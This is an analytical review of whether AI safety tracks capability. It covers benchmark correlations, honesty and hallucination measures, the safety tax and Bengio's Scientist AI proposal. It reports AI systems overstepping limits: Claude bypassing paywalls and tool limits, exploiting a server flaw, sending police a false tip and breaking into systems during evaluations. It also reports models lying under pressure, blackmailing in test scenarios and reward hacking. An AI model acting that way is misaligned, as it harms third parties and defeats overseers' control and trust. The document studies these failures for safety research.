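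Benchmarks can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it, because automatic tests can be too strict. OpenAI pointed out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a valid solution that works differently.

This evidence fits Karnofsky's view better than the reward hacking does. A programmer who receives working code without documentation can call it incompetent or say it isn't what the project's developers wanted, and the choice makes little practical difference. METR noted that many of the faults might be easy to fix with a reminder. The tests didn't measure part of doing the job well, and better measures of capability would include it.

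### When the model does not know the answer

A model that doesn't know something can say so or make up an answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on a broad range of topics. The same answers produce two scores. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right. The other score, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate", covers only the questions the model did not get right, and can be written as

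guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions left unanswered)

if partly correct answers are set aside.

A model can rank near the top for knowledge and still guess more often than not when it doesn't know the answer. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 in both Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index and accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but its guessing rate was 59%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a guessing rate of 55%.

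Whether a high guessing rate makes a model worse depends on what wrong answers cost. Imagine one model that answers 600 questions out of 1,000 correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, which gives 236 wrong answers. A second model gets only 500 right but guesses on 4% of the rest, which gives 20 wrong answers. If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs *k* points, their totals are

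first model: 600 − 236*k*

second model: 500 − 20*k*

The second model wins once *k* exceeds about 0.46. A benchmark that counts only right answers sets *k* to zero, so the first model wins and guessing never hurts its score. That might be reasonable for someone who writes pub quiz questions and checks every answer, but a nurse looking up a dose would set *k* far above 0.46. *Jeopardy!*, the game Watson played, also set *k* above zero.

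Developers can reduce guessing. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher on the overall index, but its guessing rate, which users care about, rose to 59%.

### What Claude did on other people's websites

A model that can use a web browser can affect people who never asked it for anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its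 web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

The cases arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a summary of the report on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean software developers' forum. Nobody had asked Claude to attack anything. Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Customers also pay for persistence. If a benchmark checked only whether Claude had obtained the data, getting past a paywall would count as a success.

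In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote on the form, "I may have information regarding this case." The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not tell the police about it until 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

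*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. PyTorchKR adds that Anthropic thought clearer instructions about which actions and networks were allowed might have prevented some of the failures. This makes the failures look partly like misunderstandings, which a more capable model might avoid. But Anthropic acknowledged that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it could not rely on clear instructions alone and would also use alignment training and automatic filters.

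### Product defects and the failures a market notices

It is reasonable to call all of these failures product defects. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) did so for GPT-4o, comparing OpenAI's account to the report a company writes after its service goes down, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". On this reading, a sycophantic chatbot is a bad chatbot, and its maker will fix it for the same reason it fixes a crash.

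OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. METR noted that reward hacking is bad for users and therefore for developers' profits. GPT-6.2 Astra drew complaints on its release despite its high scores. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and promised to prioritise it.

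Kruel had predicted roughly this, with people noticing and correcting small faults while the systems are still weak. Karnofsky could add that users rejected a very intelligent model because it didn't do what they wanted, so they ultimately apply one standard. He would be right about the standard, but nobody can apply it directly. Companies have to rely on benchmarks, ratings and trials, each of which leaves something out. The sycophantic update had passed OpenAI's existing measures of usefulness, and the company needed a new test to detect the fault. Capability and good behaviour can therefore need different tests even when both are part of a good product.

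METR also pointed out that reward hacking had persisted in models from several developers despite their incentive to remove it, which suggested that it might be hard to fix. Customer demand is not enough to fix a problem if nobody knows how. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than GPT-6 Astra, which shows that a later model may also partly lose an earlier fix.

Customers are most likely to notice faults that are frequent, obvious and unpleasant to them. Sycophancy was frequent, but many users enjoyed it, so it appeared as an improvement in the A/B test. Customers may not notice a made-up fact for months, and those who never do have no reason to complain.

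Rare faults are hard to notice even in a good trial. Suppose a company tests two versions of a system in 100,000 conversations each. If the new version raises the share of satisfied users from 60% to 61%, the difference is more than four times the standard error, so the company can be confident that it is real. If the new version also raises the rate of some serious harm from one conversation in 100,000 to three, the company should expect one case with the old version and three with the new, a difference that could easily be chance. If 500 million users each had one conversation a week, the same increase would mean 10,000 extra cases every week.

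Users can also fail to notice when a company deliberately limits a model. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had restricted Claude Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users when the restrictions applied. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Most customers would never have encountered them, and those who did might have thought the model was bad at the task. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restrictions visible.

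Market pressure is weakest when somebody other than the customer bears the harm. The Philadelphia police were not Anthropic's customers in this case, so they could not switch to another supplier. Neither could the owners of the websites whose restrictions Claude bypassed. A company may still correct such faults because its staff care about them, or because it fears bad publicity or legal trouble. But those reasons only apply if somebody finds out, and in Philadelphia Anthropic took more than two months to tell the police.

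Some failures happen in testing, before there are any customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four serious cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the evaluations, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed some transcripts, including one with a fourth case, so Anthropic widened it to about 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out. The wider search found no others of similar severity. Cybersecurity evaluations normally count breaking into a system as a success, so the score alone would not have shown that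 the system belonged to somebody else.

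## Whether capability and safety rise together or trade off

Even when capability and safety need separate tests, their scores could be closely related. Models that do well on one might nearly always do well on the other, as Kruel's trend suggests, or developers might have to give up some capability to make a model safer.

Researchers have studied the relationship between capability and safety in two ways. Some compare many finished models, and others train one model to be safer and test it before and after. The two methods can give different answers. More capable models could usually be safer, even if training a particular model to be safer leaves its capability unchanged or reduces it.

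### One capability score for 26 models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared finished models. The title refers to their suspicion that some of what people call progress in safety is ordinary progress in capability.

They took the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its average was zero and all twelve had the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make a weighted total vary as much as possible from model to model. A model's capability score is that total:

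capability = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

where each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. Models that are good at one of the twelve tend to be good at the others, so this one number captured about 71% of the variation in the results. It ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

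ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0.

Suppose five models take two safety tests:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Rank on first safety test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 |
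| Rank on second safety test | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | −0.1 |

On the first test, only D and E change places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the second, the differences are 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2, so their squares add up to 22 and the correlation is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. The capability ranks therefore predict the first safety ranking almost perfectly but are little help in predicting the second.

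### Which safety tests tracked capability

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. They counted a correlation with capability below 0.4 as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.8 is at least as close to capability as many capability benchmarks are to each other.

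| What a good score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that a model acting as judge rates highly | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Gives answers that people vote for | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
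| Resists human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Behaves ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena support Karnofsky's view. Both try to measure which answers people prefer, and more capable models mostly scored higher. Ren and colleagues concluded that many distinctions between capability and alignment with human preferences are "distinctions without a difference", at least as these tests measure alignment.

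The sycophancy result is worse for his argument because the more capable models were more sycophantic. The following year, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, also worked slightly better on the more capable models.

The strongly negative figure for weapons knowledge is less surprising, because the test rates a model as safer when it gets biology questions wrong. A model that answers them correctly might still refuse to help anyone build a weapon.

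Ren and colleagues suggested that scores on tests of what a model knows tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not. They warned against relying on this rule without measuring the correlation. For example, within the bias benchmark BBQ, the correlation with capability was −0.37 for questions where the passage leaves the answer open and the model should say so, but 0.77 for questions where the passage supplies the answer.

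### What a high correlation leaves open

Capability and safety would still be distinct even if their rank correlation were 1. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so the safest of the five models in the example could fail half of the safety test without changing any of the figures. A buyer who needs a model that almost never fails would therefore learn very little from knowing that the most capable model is also the safest.

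Sometimes a safety test tracks capability because its scoring rule includes capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Imagine one model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Their scores are

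first model: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

second model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Two models can describe their own uncertainty perfectly, yet the one that answers more questions correctly can get a much better Brier score. In *Safetywashing*, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.20. Whether calibration can be measured separately from capability therefore depends on the formula a researcher chooses, much as it did with accuracy and guessing rates.

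In other cases, a model can fail a safety test because it lacks capability rather than because it is unsafe. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) quotes a question from the bias benchmark BBQ, which says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that assumes men are stronger will answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Across 53 models, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

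The opposite can happen in another bias test, where a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and gets a lower score if its predictions differ by race or sex. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model may score worse because it knows more about existing inequality, which would make knowledge appear to cause bias.

Capability and safety scores can also be correlated because of a third factor. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Attacks tended to succeed less often where a model scored higher on a general knowledge test, but this correlation shrank from −0.47 to −0.03 after the researchers removed the average for each model and each language. For instance, models scored better in Spanish than in German, but attacks in Spanish succeeded more often. General ability in a language did not by itself explain how safe a model was in that language.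 The prompts also varied by country, so the researchers could not tell whether the remaining differences came from the language or the country.

### Separating honesty from knowledge

A model can do better on TruthfulQA, which is meant to test whether it tells the truth, by knowing more. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's beliefs and is intended to mislead somebody, so a model that sincerely repeats a falsehood is inaccurate but honest.

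In the test, researchers first pressure the model to say something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. They then ask about the same fact three times neutrally, with two extra questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. If the pressured statement contradicts the belief, the model has lied. Comparing the belief with the true answer gives a separate accuracy score.

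Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of the fall in honesty may come from how the benchmark scores answers. Under this definition a model can lie only if it has a consistent belief, so the main honesty score counts a model without one as honest. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 50% of questions and a large one on 90%, and each lies on 40% of the questions where it has a belief. The small model then lies on 20% of all questions and the large one on 36%, even though their rate of lying when they have a belief is the same. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that extra training compute did not make models honest, but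 weaker evidence that it made them dishonest.

Ren and colleagues also tried to make two small Llama models more honest. Instructing the models to be truthful raised their honesty scores by 12 and 9 percentage points, and adjusting their internal activity raised the scores by 7 and 13. The models still lied, but both methods improved honesty without training a larger model, which would be unexpected if honesty were simply a result of knowing more.

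### Newer models

Desai and colleagues extended the comparison to 56 benchmarks. The capability tests mostly ranked models similarly, but the safety tests often did not, even when they were meant to measure the same thing. Scores on some safety tests, such as those for privacy and unsafe behaviour, had a strong negative correlation with capability. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024. If safety tests give such different results, nobody can say that safety as a whole rises or falls with capability.

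Test format also mattered. Whether a language model marked the answers was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than their subject was. Some of the apparent independence between capability and safety may therefore come from comparing multiple-choice tests with tests marked by a language model.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks. They combined two tests of knowledge into a capability score. Models with higher scores tended to do better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks of secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Mistral Large blackmailed somebody or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, compared with 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

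The negative figure came from 21 models. When the researchers added 19 more, it weakened to −0.16, with a margin of error that still included −0.44. Another of their results shows more clearly how unreliable small samples can be. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

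A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. On the test of harmful tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of the 18 models, and it was one of the weakest on difficult science questions. A failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe, just as a refusal does. A stronger model that refused equally often would get a worse safety score because it would complete more of the tasks.

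Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who had developed them. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and for more than half in how well they resisted jailbreaks. These figures are rough because the sample included only a few models from each developer, but they suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal to safety at any given level of capability.

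More recent models also show that greater capability does not reliably bring greater safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well 15 models apply abstract human rights to people's actual lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the harm score, where higher is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on safety. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable model by 0.54 points but was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability.

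These comparisons support statistical separability for several kinds of safety, but they cover only models that companies chose to release, usually after testing them and correcting faults. If a company holds back a capable model because it behaves badly, it never appears in the data, and capable models look safer than they are. Karnofsky might see this as support for his argument, since he expected selection by developers to produce Friendliness. But comparing finished models cannot show whether making a model safer would have reduced its capability.

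### Two early experiments in training

To measure that cost, researchers have to change a model and test it before and after. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as

safety tax = *J*(before) − *J*(after)

where *J* is the model's performance on reasoning tests. If the result is zero or negative, there is no tax. People use "alignment tax" more broadly for any capability lost, or extra expense, in making a system safer.

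*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI made InstructGPT by applying RLHF to GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT model had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

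Both sides of the old dispute can use this result. Karnofsky's side can point out that training a model to do what people want also made it a better product. The Institute's side can reply that making the model a hundred times larger had not achieved this, and that OpenAI needed a separate stage of training with its own data. The experiment supports the view that safety and capability are separable in design, because OpenAI could change how a finished model treated instructions while keeping most of its skill.

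The new training also lowered scores on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining into the RLHF, without making people like the answers any less. Safety improved unevenly. InstructGPT made up information about half as often on tasks such as summarising and was somewhat less toxic when told to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

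A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, including Amodei, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the alignment tax depended on model size. Their small models lost a lot of ability after RLHF. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tasks given without examples, and about as well on tasks given with a few. They answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training harms the capabilities of large models.

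Some of this "alignment bonus" probably came from following instructions better rather than knowing more, since it disappeared when the models could see examples of what to do. Bai and colleagues also warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones. Results from small models alone would have made the tax look unavoidable.

They did find a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. When they trained a model to judge which of two answers was more helpful, it did much worse than chance at judging which was less harmful, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is usually the most harmful one. Among models trained on both kinds of data, the larger ones were better at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness.

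Refusing harmful requests can conflict with answering harmless ones, but a model can also get better at both. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones, and refuses 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Its developers could make it more suspicious, so that it refuses 95 harmful requests but also 200 harmless ones, which is a trade-off. But a model that understands requests better might refuse 95 harmful ones and still only 45 harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which fits the first pattern. Bai and colleagues' larger judges fit the second. Better understanding helps in this way only if the model acts on it.

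### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, reopened the question. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model and a version of it that other researchers had trained to reason. They then trained copies of the reasoning model on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, using two datasets. Examples in DirectRefusal contained a short, fixed line of thought followed by an immediate refusal, while those in SafeChain contained long reasoning before the refusal.

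| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training made a model much more capable but much less safe. Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset then made it very safe, but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before the reasoning training. Training on the SafeChain dataset instead reduced its reasoning ability much less, but improved its safety far less than DirectRefusal did. The researchers concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

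Their results for two other reasoning models make this less convincing. After training on SafeChain, LIMO fell from 49.5% to 41.4% on graduate-level science questions, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on the same questions, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. If safety gains required a loss of capability, LIMO should have gained more safety than the DeepSeek model, because it lost more capability.

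The training itself may have caused much of the loss. A model trained to give the same short line of thought a thousand times may get worse at longer reasoning on any subject. Researchers could test this by training another copy on equally short answers to harmless questions and checking whether its reasoning suffers as much.

The measure of harm is also broad. One of Huang and colleagues' example questions asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. They count answering it as a violation, though many people would call a refusal unhelpful. A model can therefore improve its safety score partly by refusing requests that hardly anyone needs it to refuse.

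### Reasoning about safety, and lowering the cost

Three months before Huang and colleagues' study, OpenAI described a way to use reasoning for safety in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). A model learns the text of the company's safety rules. When it receives a request, it works out in its chain of thought which rules apply, then drafts an answer that follows them. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's post *On Deliberative Alignment*, OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, did dramatically better than GPT-4o on a range of safety benchmarks.

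This looks like a case of capability helping safety, because a model that reasons well can apply a rule to a situation its trainers did not think of. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in its reasoning as well as its safety training, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Measuring that would take four versions of one model, with only reasoning, only the rules, both, and neither.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) has similar evidence. The three safest of the 32 models it ranks were all reasoning models, which the paper attributes to their ability to reason and reflect. But in Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. The two findings are compatible if reasoning makes a model better at whatever its training taught it to aim for. The 2026 study also found that further training, including training one model on another's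 answers, could make models less safe.

Later research has looked for the source of the safety tax. Huang and colleagues had guessed that SafeChain did so little damage to the DeepSeek model because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) develops a similar explanation. When developers train a model to copy whole answers that it would not have produced itself, every word changes the network, including the many that have nothing to do with safety. The paper's method trains the model on its own answers and concentrates the correction on the few words that determine whether it complies. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning.

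*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that others have tried freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* selects training examples of moderate difficulty and uses rewards that a program can check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds text about well-behaved AI during pretraining and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

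If these methods work as reported, much of the early tax came from crude training rather than from any deep conflict between safety and intelligence. Some capability is often still lost, though. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to remove the tax still left a slight loss. The survey goes too far in defining the tax as something safety training "will inevitably" cause, because Bai and colleagues had already found large models that improved with such training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, more reasonably recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must fall.

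Tests of mathematics and science can also miss losses in usefulness that users notice. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures these losses on harmless requests by comparing each safety-trained model with a version without safety training in the same language. Without that comparison, safety training would seem to have worsened a model that was always poor at a language. The comparison can isolate the training's effect on ordinary users, but the results apply only to the models, languages and requests tested.

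*Alignment Pretraining* points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it reduces capability only slightly and fits easily into how they already train models. Even a small loss of capability could therefore keep an effective technique out of products people use.

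## Whether safety is built in from the start, trained in later or placed around the model

A safety method's effectiveness and the resources it requires depend partly on when developers apply it. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei argued about this at a meeting in October 2013, and AI developers have since tried or planned most of the options they discussed.

### The 2013 conversation

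In the transcript that MIRI published, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of taking safety results to "a random AGI project 30 years from now" and using them to make its system safe. He said the project's staff would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, saying that engineers who need guarantees about a program's behaviour choose a different architecture from engineers who just want to solve a problem with little effort. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is not what people would build if they had started with safety.

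Yudkowsky did not require designers to understand every part of a system. If one component searches for mathematical proofs and another checks them, the designers need not understand how the search works, provided it can't break out and interfere with everything else. He was fairly relaxed about components that only form beliefs about the world, strict about those that choose actions, and strictest about any that could rewrite the system, because one error there might change the system's purpose. A designer who starts with a Friendly architecture therefore knows where opaque parts are harmless. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about building the whole system from opaque parts and then trying to fit a Friendly architecture over it.

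Steinhardt was less convinced that safety had to come first. On his sliding scale, adding safety later takes more technical research. Building it in from the ground up takes the least research but much more outreach, presumably because someone has to persuade the people building AGI to do so.

Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky imagined an AI as 80 modules stacked together like Lego, and at what level the system's overall goals began to matter. He didn't see why it should be the lowest. He gave the hypothetical example of a broad vision system sold by Google, based on something like a neural network, that could help fly a plane or guide a robot. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to put it in a Friendly AI if people understood the learning algorithm and the module made no decisions. He would be considerably more nervous about a module that controlled the system's own thinking. In his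 view, then, goals begin to matter where a system chooses actions or changes itself, and the two men disagreed less than it had first seemed.

They still disagreed sharply about testing. In a new version of his smiling-faces story, Yudkowsky described an AI that can at first make people smile only by making them happy. Its programmers watch it produce happiness 10,000 times in a row. Then it becomes able to make smiling faces directly, and it stops producing happiness. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei found it strange that an AI with such a detailed model of people would have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference between happiness and smiling faces all along, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. They had seen only its behaviour, which fitted either goal until the AI could make smiling faces directly.

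Amodei then suggested that being safe and working might be correlated, because many potentially dangerous AIs would first fail through mistakes about the world. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that although an AI has to work in order to be safe, it doesn't have to be safe in order to work. Much like Bensinger, he argued that failure exposes an AI's mistaken beliefs about the world, where "reality bites back", but not its wrong values.

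Yudkowsky also estimated that about 10% of the work on Friendly AI would go into getting the top-level rule for the AI's goals right, and 90% into building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself. If that is correct, hardly any of Friendliness can be a separate component, since most of the work is building the AI itself in a particular way.

Today's language models fit none of these descriptions well. The same parameters store a network's knowledge and determine its next word, so nobody can confine the opaque part to forming beliefs. By Yudkowsky's standard, developers work in the wrong order, building a model first and trying to make it safe afterwards, yet they have changed the behaviour of finished models a great deal with RLHF. Experiments are needed to establish how secure those changes are, but some researchers would rather not depend on the results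 and want to start again with a different kind of system.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, leads the best-known current attempt to design AI for safety from the start. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates how likely statements are to be true, but has no goals of its own. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. The 2013 group had disagreed about a similar idea, a question-answering system. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt and Amodei thought such a system was relatively plausible and expected to be able to examine its internal state, while Yudkowsky thought it would be really hard to build.

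Bengio blames both pretraining and RLHF for giving models unwanted goals. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and RLHF then rewards answers for their effect on the person who judges them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proposed changing both the data and the training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

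The data would distinguish what people say from what is true. A language model trained on an advertisement for a diet pill learns to continue the text as the advertiser would. Scientist AI would record that the advertiser said the pill works, and would treat "the pill works" as one possible explanation of why the advertiser said so. Most writing would enter the data as a record of what somebody said, and only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count as observed facts. A user could then ask whether the pill works and get a probability instead of an imitation of an advertisement.

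The training would never reward the predictor for what its answers cause, a rule Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. For example, if a system that forecasts bank failures announces that a bank will fail, frightened customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A developer who kept whichever version had the best record in use might end up with one that causes bank failures. The rule allows developers to add the bank's failure to the data for a later training run, but not to choose between versions based on what each version's forecasts caused.

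The rule blocks many kinds of steering but not all. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor that pushed the number towards 5, for example, would break the rule, because a mirror-image predictor would push it towards −5 and nothing known beforehand favours either one. A predictor that pushed the number towards zero would be allowed, because its mirror image would also push towards zero.

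A separate program, the guardrail, would decide whether to release each answer. It would ask the predictor how likely some specified harm is if the system releases the answer, and how likely if it does not. It would withhold the answer if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) and α is a limit that the designers choose. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the difference is about 0.69, so a guardrail with α set to 0.5 would withhold it.

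Small increases can add up, however. A thousand answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 would all pass, but if their effects added together, they would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that designers must check or assume that this will not happen in a given use.

### The safety theorem

Training could in principle produce any of an enormous number of predictors, some of them dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm beyond a second limit, which covers the whole period of use. Their main result is

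chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose untrained, randomly generated predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

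The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and disaster happens only if it misjudges 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, independently of the others, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the predictor for causing harm.

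They say that the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the number could be very different. A predictor with a single blind spot, such as underestimating how flattery affects vulnerable people, might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that blind spot, *R* would be at least 1%. Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly yet. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

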